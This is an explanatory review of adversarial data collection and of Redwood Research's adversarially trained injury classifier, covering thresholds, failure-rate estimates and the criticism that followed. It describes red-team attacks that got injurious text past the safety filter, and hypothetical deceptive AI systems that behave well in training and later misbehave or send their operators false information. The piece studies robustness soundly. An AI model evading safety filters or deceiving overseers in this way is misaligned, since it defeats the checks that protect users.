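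Wrong labels may also have contributed to the fooled set's poor results. Checkers saw only about a fifth of the questions, so some of the apparent failures were probably writers' mistakes. In Adversarial NLI, where other people had confirmed every error, the errors were more useful for training than the unverified examples.

The study also tested a fairly weak form of attack. The original BERT scored 45.2 on the random adversarial questions and 49.1 on the ordinary ones, so the ordinary questions were nearly as hard for it even though their writers never saw a model. More determined adversaries might have produced both larger gains and larger losses.

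The results for mixtures are consistent with "Beat the AI", where combining the data removed the loss, because both studies found no loss on the ordinary source in the mixture. RoBERTa scored between 80.0 and 80.4 on the Natural Questions development set whichever of the three sets the researchers added. The losses appeared on datasets outside the mixture. Ordinary data protect performance on their own kind of question, but a developer can't assume that they protect it on other kinds.

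### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Writers in the randomised study attacked a model that was never retrained. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that the benefits would appear only after many rounds of retraining. To make that many rounds practical, they used only ten passages from old books. The task was natural language inference, with two labels for whether or not the hypothesis follows from the passage.

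Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses a round for 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, another attacked a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third attacked a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written. Three other people labelled each hypothesis, and two more labelled it if they disagreed. The researchers kept a hypothesis only if the first three agreed or if four of the five did. This left between 6,900 and 7,700 hypotheses per group.

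As the rounds went on, writers fooled the updated model less often but fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate. Tired or careless writers probably don't explain the decline, since they would have fooled the fixed model less often too. The retraining probably made the updated model harder to fool.

For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages without a model in the loop, then dropped 21 on which people disagreed too much. A model trained on all 20 rounds from the third group got 84.4% right. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on the ordinary hypotheses, which implies that model got about 79% right. The model trained on data written against the fixed model scored between the two. All three differences between the models were statistically significant. People still did much better, at 93.2%.

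Ordinary data had been the best choice during the first four rounds. Wallace and colleagues think that a small set of varied and difficult examples is hard to learn from, whereas a large one covers more of what the task requires. Hypotheses written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, two more than the ordinary hypotheses, and they grew grammatically more complex from round to round. Their labels were also harder to guess from the hypothesis alone, with a model guessing correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary data.

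An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value, because accuracy soon levelled off with more ordinary examples.

The advantage partly carried over to another model. ALBERT, a newer model that was not used to collect the data, reached 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the data written against the fixed model and 85.8% with the data written against the updated one. The last set gave ALBERT 16% fewer errors than the ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa, so some of the original advantage was specific to RoBERTa.

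The improvement did not carry over to other texts. Models trained on each of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the starting model on the MNLI test and on HANS, which contains pairs with misleading word overlap.

### Rounds, task or test set

Wallace and colleagues found adversarial data more useful than Kaushik and colleagues did, but the number of updates cannot be the main reason. In Wallace and colleagues' study, data written against a fixed model also beat ordinary data, and that condition closely resembles Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study, where the model never changed either. Updating the model brought a further gain.

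The test set probably explains more. Wallace and colleagues found their advantage on new hypotheses about passages that the model had already seen hundreds of times in training. The advantage disappeared when they tested on other material. Kaushik and colleagues found roughly the same with a mixture of older questions and the random adversarial set. The expert test may also have suited adversarial data, because its writers drew loosely on the categories that Williams and colleagues had created for ANLI's adversarial examples.

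The studies also differed in the amount of data per passage, with about 700 verified hypotheses in the 20-round experiment and about three questions in the randomised study. In the 20-round experiment, ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds, or roughly the first 220 hypotheses per passage, so the randomised study may have stopped well before adversarial data would have become more useful. Stricter checking of labels could also have contributed. Because each study used a single task and the studies differed in these other ways, we can't tell whether question answering benefits less than inference.

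### When progress stalls in theory

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked whether more rounds must lead to better models. In their mathematical model, *D* is the distribution of all the inputs that matter, and *D*<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary data. In round *t*, developers train a classifier that makes mistakes on at most a share ε of the current training mix *D<sub>t</sub>*. Writers then find every input in *D* that it gets wrong. If *F<sub>t</sub>* is the distribution of those failures, the next mix gives equal weight to the ordinary data and to each batch of failures so far:

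$$D_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+2}\left(D_0 + F_0 + F_1 + \dots + F_t\right)$$

At the end, all the classifiers vote on each input and the majority decides.

Three rounds greatly reduce the error rate. A majority vote of three classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them make the same mistake, and each later classifier can repeat only a small share of the earlier failures because it has trained on them. If the ordinary data represent *D* well, the vote is wrong on at most 11ε² of inputs, or 0.11% when ε is 1%.

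More rounds do not guarantee a better result. For any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and the votes, there are cases where the vote is wrong on at least ε²/8 of inputs.

A small example shows how a mistake can survive. Suppose that *D* consists of 100 equally common texts, all of which appear in the ordinary data, and that ε is 10%. Every classifier gets ten texts wrong. One is always the sentence about the saw and the nine fingers, and the other nine are texts that no other classifier gets wrong. Each classifier is then wrong on 10% of the ordinary texts and on 10% of every earlier batch of failures, because the saw sentence is the only one of the ten it gets wrong. Its error rate on the whole mix is therefore exactly 10%, the most the model allows.

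After three rounds, the vote is right on 99 texts, because at most one classifier gets each of them wrong, but it is wrong on the saw sentence, which all three classifiers get wrong. After eleven rounds the result is still 99 out of 100. The saw sentence has been in every batch of failures, but it never makes up more than 10% of the training mix, so a classifier with a permitted error rate of 10% can keep missing it. In this example, no new mistakes are left after the eleventh round. The proof by Shirali and colleagues uses a larger collection with some slack, so the sequence can continue indefinitely.

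A real classifier might well learn the saw sentence after seeing it in so many batches. The theorem shows only that progress can stall. To see how often it does, Shirali and colleagues simulated the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on SNLI. They used small models and, in place of human writers, gave more weight to the examples each model got wrong. They had kept only examples that a model of the same kind could classify correctly, so zero errors were possible in principle. In both simulations the vote stopped improving before reaching zero errors. Runs in which early classifiers shared mistakes, as in the example, tended to end with more errors.

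Performance kept improving over 20 rounds in the experiment by Wallace and colleagues. This is consistent with the theorem, because its three rounds are not comparable with three rounds of a real project. Writers in the theory find every failure at once, whereas 550 hypotheses uncover only some of them. Real developers can also lower ε by collecting more data or using a better model.

Uncertain labels make the problem worse. Suppose that 5% of inputs are so ambiguous that their labels are effectively random, and that the classifier is wrong on another 1%. The classifier will disagree with the label on half of the ambiguous inputs, or 2.5% of all inputs, so about 71% of its apparent failures will be ambiguous cases. If developers mix these failures equally with the ordinary data, the share of ambiguous inputs rises from 5% to 38% in a single round. The obvious defence is to have independent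 checkers discard disputed examples, but the theory does not include this step.

Shirali and colleagues also propose running the three-round procedure three times, adding the failures of the earlier votes each time, and then taking a vote among the three results. This lowers the guaranteed maximum to 543ε³. With ε at 1%, the maximum falls only from 0.11% to 0.054%, although collection takes nine rounds instead of three.

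### Fairness to the model in the loop

Test sets that people write against one model may unfairly lower its score relative to other models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this mainly with an algorithm that removes easy examples from existing tests, using 18 models to identify which examples were easy. The stronger the model used for filtering, the lower every model scored. In smaller experiments on ANLI and AdversarialQA, scores also fell in general, but they fell disproportionately for the model the examples were written against.

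Testing models on questions written against one of them can reverse their ranking, as the scores in "Beat the AI" show. After training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets, RoBERTa beat BERT by 74.1 to 71.0 on the questions written against BiDAF, which were collected with neither model in the loop. RoBERTa also led by 65.1 to 62.2 on the questions written against BERT, but BERT led by 54.2 to 52.7 on those written against RoBERTa. A developer who had only this last test would pick the model that did worse on the other two.

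### Mix, updates and choice of model

The safest training mix includes ordinary data from every source the model has to handle. In "Beat the AI", adversarial questions made up between a tenth and a quarter of the successful mixtures, but none of these studies varied the share systematically, so the best value is unknown. The randomised study also gives a reason to keep the writers' unsuccessful attempts, once someone has checked their labels. These attempts cost nothing extra to write and restore some of the easier material. If the budget covers only a few hundred examples on a narrow subject, ordinary data are a better purchase than adversarial data.

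Frequent updates seem worthwhile if collection will continue for many rounds. Wallace and colleagues could update daily because a round took about 24 hours, whereas Redwood retrained its classifier only a few times. The 20-round experiment didn't test updating every five or ten rounds, which might have given most of the benefit. The theory suggests keeping the old classifiers, since its guarantee applies to their joint vote and not to the latest one alone. Developers also need to track how often checkers disagree, because another round is likely to teach the model noise when most new failures are disputed.

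The best model for writers to try to fool depends on how the developers will use the data. A weaker model is easier to fool, and it gave the better training set when RoBERTa trained only on adversarial questions. When the training mix also included plenty of ordinary data, the strongest available model was the better choice. If the data will be used as a test to compare several models, writers should attack all of those models or none of them.

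How much the data helps also depends on the model trained on it. BiDAF gained nothing from training on the questions it had failed, while BERT and RoBERTa gained about 20 points from training on theirs. All the models in these experiments are tiny by 2026 standards, and current ones may differ from RoBERTa as much as RoBERTa did from BiDAF.

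## Testing whether training made the classifier harder to fool

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood trained four classifiers, each with one more set of attacks than the one before. To separate the effect of adversarial data from the effect of more data, they removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so every classifier learned from 166,210 snippets. Adversarial snippets made up 11% of the final classifier's training data. For each mix of training data, the researchers trained 25 copies with different settings and random starting points, and kept the one that missed the fewest injuries.

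They then had people attack the classifiers, and ran the classifiers on a large random sample of ordinary text. Ziegler told Filan that the two tests loosely match two ways a deceptive AI system could fail after behaving well in training. It could wait for a clear sign that training was over, or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably never see it.

### How strict the filter was

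Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it harder to fool, whatever its training. To compare the four classifiers fairly, the researchers gave each the lowest threshold that hardly affected the quality of the stories.

Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered completions for the same prompt and picked the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. For any classifier and threshold, the researchers could then keep only the completions that would have passed and calculate how often those had won. If no completion for a prompt passed, they counted that prompt as a loss. The win rate would be 50% if filtering did no harm. The researchers chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%.

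The thresholds were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the filter rejected any completion that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. To check the result, the researchers filtered new completions for 5,000 prompts and had people compare them with unfiltered ones.

| Classifier | Attacks in its training data | Threshold | Wins for filtered completions | Harmless completions rejected |
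|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 0.174% | 49.3% | 25.5% |
| Manual | Hand-written | 0.208% | 49.6% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | Hand-written and paraphrased | 0.174% | 49.2% | 27.8% |
| Final | Hand-written, paraphrased and tool-assisted | 0.18% | 49.4% | 24.5% |

This strictness made each classifier reject about a quarter of harmless completions. The manual classifier, for example, rejected a sentence about trucks with a large red button on the back.

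While running, the filter rejected 50 to 60% of the completions GPT-Neo proposed, because difficult prompts need many attempts. Suppose the filter accepts every completion for three quiet scenes but only one in five for a fight. If GPT-Neo writes one completion for each scene, the filter rejects 20% of them on average. If GPT-Neo keeps writing until every scene has an acceptable completion, it needs about eight attempts, five of them for the fight, and the filter rejects four, or 50%.

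A filter this conservative is workable for a story generator, which can write another sentence when one is rejected. Ziegler agreed with Filan that a story can continue in many equally good ways, and guessed that such a conservative filter would do more damage on a task with fewer good answers. A website that filters stories written by people could hardly reject a quarter of its harmless submissions.

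### Attacks on the four classifiers

Contractors with the tool took twice as long on average to fool the final classifier as to fool the baseline. Without the tool, they took 2.2 times as long, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 3.5. Training therefore made the classifier harder to fool with or without the tool, though contractors could still fool it in less than an hour.

The time needed to find each failure with the tool rose with each set of attacks the researchers added to the training data. The manual and paraphrase classifiers took longer to fool than the baseline, although neither had trained on tool-assisted rewrites, so training on one kind of attack gave some protection against another. The manual classifier's improvement can't be due to a stricter threshold, since its threshold was the loosest of the four.

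Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks that contractors had aimed at the other three. An attack always fools its own target, because the tool accepts only attacks that do. The final classifier caught most of the attacks on the earlier classifiers, but the attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones.

Some attacks would have failed against any new classifier, whether or not it was trained adversarially. In "Beat the AI", a second copy of RoBERTa correctly answered 16% of the questions that had fooled the first. But if this were the only reason attacks failed, those that fooled the earlier classifier would have failed against the final one about as often as the reverse. The difference suggests that training removed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones. It may also be partly due to the attacks themselves, because those that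 fooled the final classifier tended to describe vaguer injuries, which any classifier would find difficult.

To see whether the remaining failures were less serious, one researcher rated ten rewrites that had fooled each classifier, from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a definite injury of the greatest severity), without knowing which classifier each had targeted. The average rating was somewhat lower for the more heavily trained classifiers.

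The highest-rated examples illustrate the difference. In the one that fooled the baseline, a man insists he is fine, someone tells him to look at his hand, and the completion is "It's your only one!" In the one that fooled the final classifier, a woman who has jumped to her death meets her mother in the afterlife, and the completion adds that her father is there too. The woman's death is explicit in the prompt, but the completion only implies that her father has died.

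Forty ratings by one member of the team are weak evidence, even though the targets were hidden from the rater. The contractors' attacks also reveal little about the worst remaining failures, since researchers at Redwood still got explicit deaths past the final classifier in about an hour or less.

### Ordinary stories

The random sample contained 2,447 injuries among 100,033 snippets. The manual classifier missed three of them and the other three classifiers missed two each. Four snippets account for all these misses:

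| What the completion reveals | Classifiers that missed it | The researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A new character, Alex, has died | Baseline, manual, paraphrase | Clearly an injury |
| Someone remembers a past life, so presumably died | All four | Technically an injury, but far from a direct description |
| Logan "didn't look so good" when last seen | Final | Probably an injury, though he may have been drunk |
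| Someone has to stay for a couple of nights | Manual | Arguably a sign that a wound is worse than it seemed |

Alex's death was the only clear injury, and only the final classifier caught it. That might be a small sign of progress, but one snippet is far too little evidence to establish it.

A user of the story generator would also care more about how often a completion that reaches the page contains an injury than about the share of injuries a classifier misses. The random sample has one completion for each prompt, so few of the accepted snippets come from prompts whose completions the filter usually rejects. In use, GPT-Neo generates completions until one passes, so these prompts produce as many published sentences as any others, and each extra attempt is another chance for an injury to get through.

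To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues gave more weight to prompts that the filter found difficult. For each prompt *x*, they generated *K* = 100 more completions and calculated the share that the classifier accepted:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[1-\hat c(x,y_k)\right]$$

Here *ĉ* is 1 if the classifier rejects the completion and 0 if it accepts it. The weight of the prompt is the inverse of that share, and the estimated failure rate is the weighted proportion of accepted snippets that people had labelled injurious:

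$$w(x)=\frac{1}{\hat p(x)},\qquad \hat F=\frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} w(x)\,c(x,y)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in A} w(x)}$$

The human label *c* is 1 for an injury and 0 otherwise, and *A* is the set of snippets that the classifier accepted. (The paper writes the sums over the whole test set, but the formula would then also count the injuries that the filter had caught.)

Suppose the filter accepts every completion for 300 quiet scenes and one completion in five for 100 fights. A sample with one completion for each scene leaves 300 accepted quiet completions and 20 accepted fights. If one of those 20 contains an injury, the simple failure rate is 1 in 320, or 0.3%. But in use, each of the 100 fights gets a published completion, and 5 of these would contain an injury, or 1.25% of all 400 completions. The estimator also gives 1.25%, because each accepted fight has a weight of 5, which makes the rate 5 ÷ (300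 + 20 × 5).

| Classifier | Estimated failures per 100,000 published completions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 | 0 to 7.0 |
| Manual | 4.9 | 0 to 10.0 |
| Paraphrase | 3.4 | 0 to 8.0 |
| Final | 2.2 | 0 to 5.6 |

Without a filter, about 2,400 of every 100,000 completions contained an injury. The baseline classifier, which had no adversarial training, cut that to 3. Nearly all the reliability on ordinary text therefore came from ordinary training and the strict threshold.

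The intervals overlap almost completely, and the true uncertainty is even larger. A prompt's weight can range from 1 to 100, and the weights of all the accepted snippets total roughly 100,000. A single missed injury with a weight of 100 would therefore raise the estimate for the final classifier from 2.2 to about 100. Ziegler and colleagues think it likely that their sample lacked a few such heavily weighted failures and that the true rates are substantially higher.

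The estimator was partly a way to use existing labels. Ziegler told Filan that the team had already labelled the sample when it realised that the simple failure rate was the wrong measure. Labelling new filtered completions would have been more direct, but each classifier would have needed its own set, which would have taken four times as many labels.

### Why this test could not show an improvement

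The baseline classifier missed only two injuries, so even a perfect classifier could only have reduced the count by two. Because a classifier that misses two on average will miss none about 14% of the time by chance, the sample could not have distinguished a perfect classifier from one no better than the baseline.

It would take roughly one to two million labelled snippets to detect that the failure rate had halved, depending on how often the two classifiers miss the same injuries. Redwood quoted about $10,000 for 30,000 labels in its random sampling, and at that price the test would cost several hundred thousand dollars.

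Some evidence suggests that the classifiers really were about equally good on ordinary text. The researchers also compared them at thresholds of up to 0.1, where each missed more injuries and a difference would have been easier to see, and again found no meaningful difference. That is partly good news, because replacing a ninth of the ordinary training data with adversarial snippets did no measurable harm.

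Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for a much lower failure rate. In hindsight, he was not very surprised by the lack of improvement on ordinary text. He also agreed that the sample may have covered only a narrow range of injuries because so many of its stories were about Alex Rider.

### Redwood's reassessment

In its September 2022 follow-up, Redwood Research was more pessimistic about the project. It reported a quick analysis of the validation set of tool-assisted rewrites, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. The analysis used a threshold of 0.5, at which the filter rejects a completion only if the classifier rates an injury as more likely than not. At this threshold, the classifier labeled over 99% of the rewrites safe.

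People had found an injury in 67% of those rewrites, so the classifier recognised at most about one in 67 of the injuries. Redwood concluded that its small model had learned little from about 6,000 adversarial examples.

This seems to contradict the paper, in which each classifier missed very few injuries in validation sets of the kinds it had trained on. The threshold explains the difference. A rewrite that scores 0.02 passes a filter with a threshold of 0.5 but fails one with a threshold of 0.0018. Most of the injurious rewrites must have scored between those two values. About a quarter of harmless completions also score above the strict threshold, so the filter could reject a rewrite for a slightly raised score, even if the classifier had not identified the injury.

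The strict threshold also made the validation rewrites easier to catch than they appear. During the training collection, contractors could submit anything that scored below 0.05, which is about 28 times the strict threshold. A rewrite that scored 0.03 counted as a success, but even the classifier it was written to fool would have rejected it at the strict threshold. The timed attacks were a harder test because contractors had to get below the strict threshold.

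Redwood also suspected that much of the gain came from the classifier learning signs of the attacks. Tool-assisted rewrites often contain odd word choices and misplaced capitals. Most of the rewrites in the training data were labelled "injurious", so a classifier could lower its loss by giving higher scores to text in that style, without getting better at recognising injuries.

This suspicion fits the lack of improvement on ordinary stories, which don't have that style. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the manual and paraphrase classifiers took longer to fool with the tool even though they had never seen text the tool had helped to write. They may have learned habits that the contractors kept when they switched to the tool.

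The follow-up analysis also shows that the final classifier had learned at most a weak association between the rewrites' style and a positive label. According to Redwood Research, 79% of the rewrites in the training set had a positive label. (The paper's figure is 62%, and the difference is probably the "Unsure" cases, which counted as injurious in training.) A classifier that reliably recognised a rewrite by its style should therefore have scored it well above 0.5, but over 99% scored lower. The association mattered only because the threshold was so strict.

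Nobody measured how much the style contributed. The researchers could have had people rewrite harmless stories with the tool and checked whether the stories' scores rose. They could also have recruited new attackers who used a different method, because their texts would not have had the same signs.

### Possible reasons for the weak results

Redwood Research's own choices might explain the result, so it did not present the project as proof that adversarial training fails. It discussed several of those choices, and the evidence that they affected the result is stronger for some than for others.

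One possible explanation was that the contractors' instructions had encouraged borderline examples. Redwood was not surprised that the classifier still let unmistakable deaths through, since it had not trained on failures like them. The low average ratings support the claim that the contractors found few such failures. But Redwood never trained a classifier on a large set of unmistakable failures, so nobody knows whether doing so would have eliminated them.

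Ziegler told Filan he would have preferred a narrow definition of injury for the tests and a broader one for training, to create a margin of safety. A doubtful case would then have been useful in training but would not have counted as a failure in the tests. Labellers in the evaluation instead had to answer "Yes" or "No". They disagreed on 10.2% of the adversarial snippets and 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

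Redwood also blamed infrequent updates. It retrained the classifier only once while contractors were collecting attacks with the tool, so they could reuse the same tactics for long periods. With more updates, the classifier might have learned to stop those tactics, forcing contractors to find new ones. Redwood hoped that eventually only attacks that looked like ordinary text would get through, and that training on those might also help with ordinary failures. The 20-round experiment on natural language inference supports frequent updates, but its gains did not extend to other texts.

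The size of the model is a third possible explanation. Ziegler and colleagues thought that many failures came from the limits of a model with 304 million parameters and that a larger one would do substantially better. They tried to give the attacks more weight in training the small model by repeating the adversarial snippets three to five times, but this had almost no effect. They also tried other formulas for the training penalty, because the standard penalty falls by the same amount when an injury's score rises from 50% to 100% as when it rises from 1% to 2%, and only the second change matters when the threshold is 2%. The resulting classifiers behaved much like the originals.

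These failed attempts make it less likely that there were too few adversarial snippets to influence training. They don't show whether the model was too small or the examples too ambiguous.

Later research gives the size explanation some support. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) covers several classification tasks, model families and kinds of attack. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool, but they learned more from each example during adversarial training. For every model in the study, extra computing power still helped attackers more than it helped defenders who used it for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues think that larger adversarially trained models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. These experiments did not repeat Redwood's, so they don't show how many of the Redwood classifier's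 failures a larger one would have avoided.

Quintin Pope, a reader, got GPT-3 to recognise one of Redwood's worst failures by having it go through the text step by step. When he asked GPT-3 directly whether the text contained violence or injury, it answered incorrectly, even though it was far larger than Redwood's classifier and nobody had designed the text to fool it. He also found that slightly changing the step-by-step instruction often produced irrelevant reasoning.

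Pope pointed out that such a classifier would give only a yes or no, not a score that could be compared with a strict threshold. He suggested asking it many times and rejecting the text if enough answers were "yes". But to match a threshold of 0.18%, the filter would need more than 500 answers for each completion, since one "yes" among fewer answers is already a larger share. Another reader, Sam Marks, proposed training a classifier on both the text and the written reasoning, which would produce a score again.

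Finally, Redwood thought it had chosen a task on which a model could fail by accident. A classifier that doesn't understand a scene may accept an injury even if, in Redwood's phrase, it is "trying its best". Redwood was really concerned about harmful behaviour that requires skill, such as an AI system breaking into its own data centre and sending its operators false information. A capable system could avoid this simply by not doing it. Redwood therefore recommended counting only vividly described injuries and training the generator itself not to write them, so that a model would need to understand injuries to fail.

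This is a good reason to question how much we can learn from the project about more capable systems, and it fits the doubtful cases among the ordinary misses. It explains the worst failures less convincingly. A sentence that says a man "died instantly" requires no subtle understanding, and the classifier accepted it only after someone had carefully chosen the words around the death.

### Criticism and replies

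Outside critics later argued that the project had been likely to fail from the start. Researchers had spent almost ten years trying to make image classifiers resist attack, and the best still failed on more than half the pictures in a standard test after changes people could barely see. Redwood's problem was harder because its attackers could change anything. The critics thought a more thorough reading of earlier work would have saved time and money.

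One reply was that almost any ambitious project looks doomed after it has failed. Another was that Adversarial NLI and similar projects were a better comparison than work on images. A member of Redwood added that he had fooled Dynabench's sentiment model by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the tool to fool Redwood's classifier. That comparison overstates how much Redwood's training helped, because its filter was also harder to fool as a result of rejecting a quarter of harmless text.

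The critics were right that attackers would keep succeeding. But Redwood could not have learned from experience with images how much longer each success would take, or whether the training would damage performance on ordinary text. A researcher who later advised Redwood objected more specifically that the team had taken on both unrestricted attacks and a definition of failure that only people could apply, and should have started with unrestricted attacks on a simpler task.

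Other readers were kinder to Redwood Research. In the comments on the follow-up, Nathan Helm-Burger thought it was now being too hard on itself and suggested using the classifier to train a generator that avoided violence. In a later review, the commenter habryka called the project reasonable and praised Redwood for openly correcting its earlier claims.

When Rubi Hudson asked why the project had ended if the team knew what to change, dmz replied that the changes would have meant starting almost from scratch. The team expected to learn faster from simpler tasks on which a program could check for failures. It planned to use these tasks to study whether training on weak attacks protects against stronger ones, and how often a model needs updating.

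Another reader later asked about plans to repeat the work with newer, larger models. The page shows no reply, and nobody appears to have published such a repeat.
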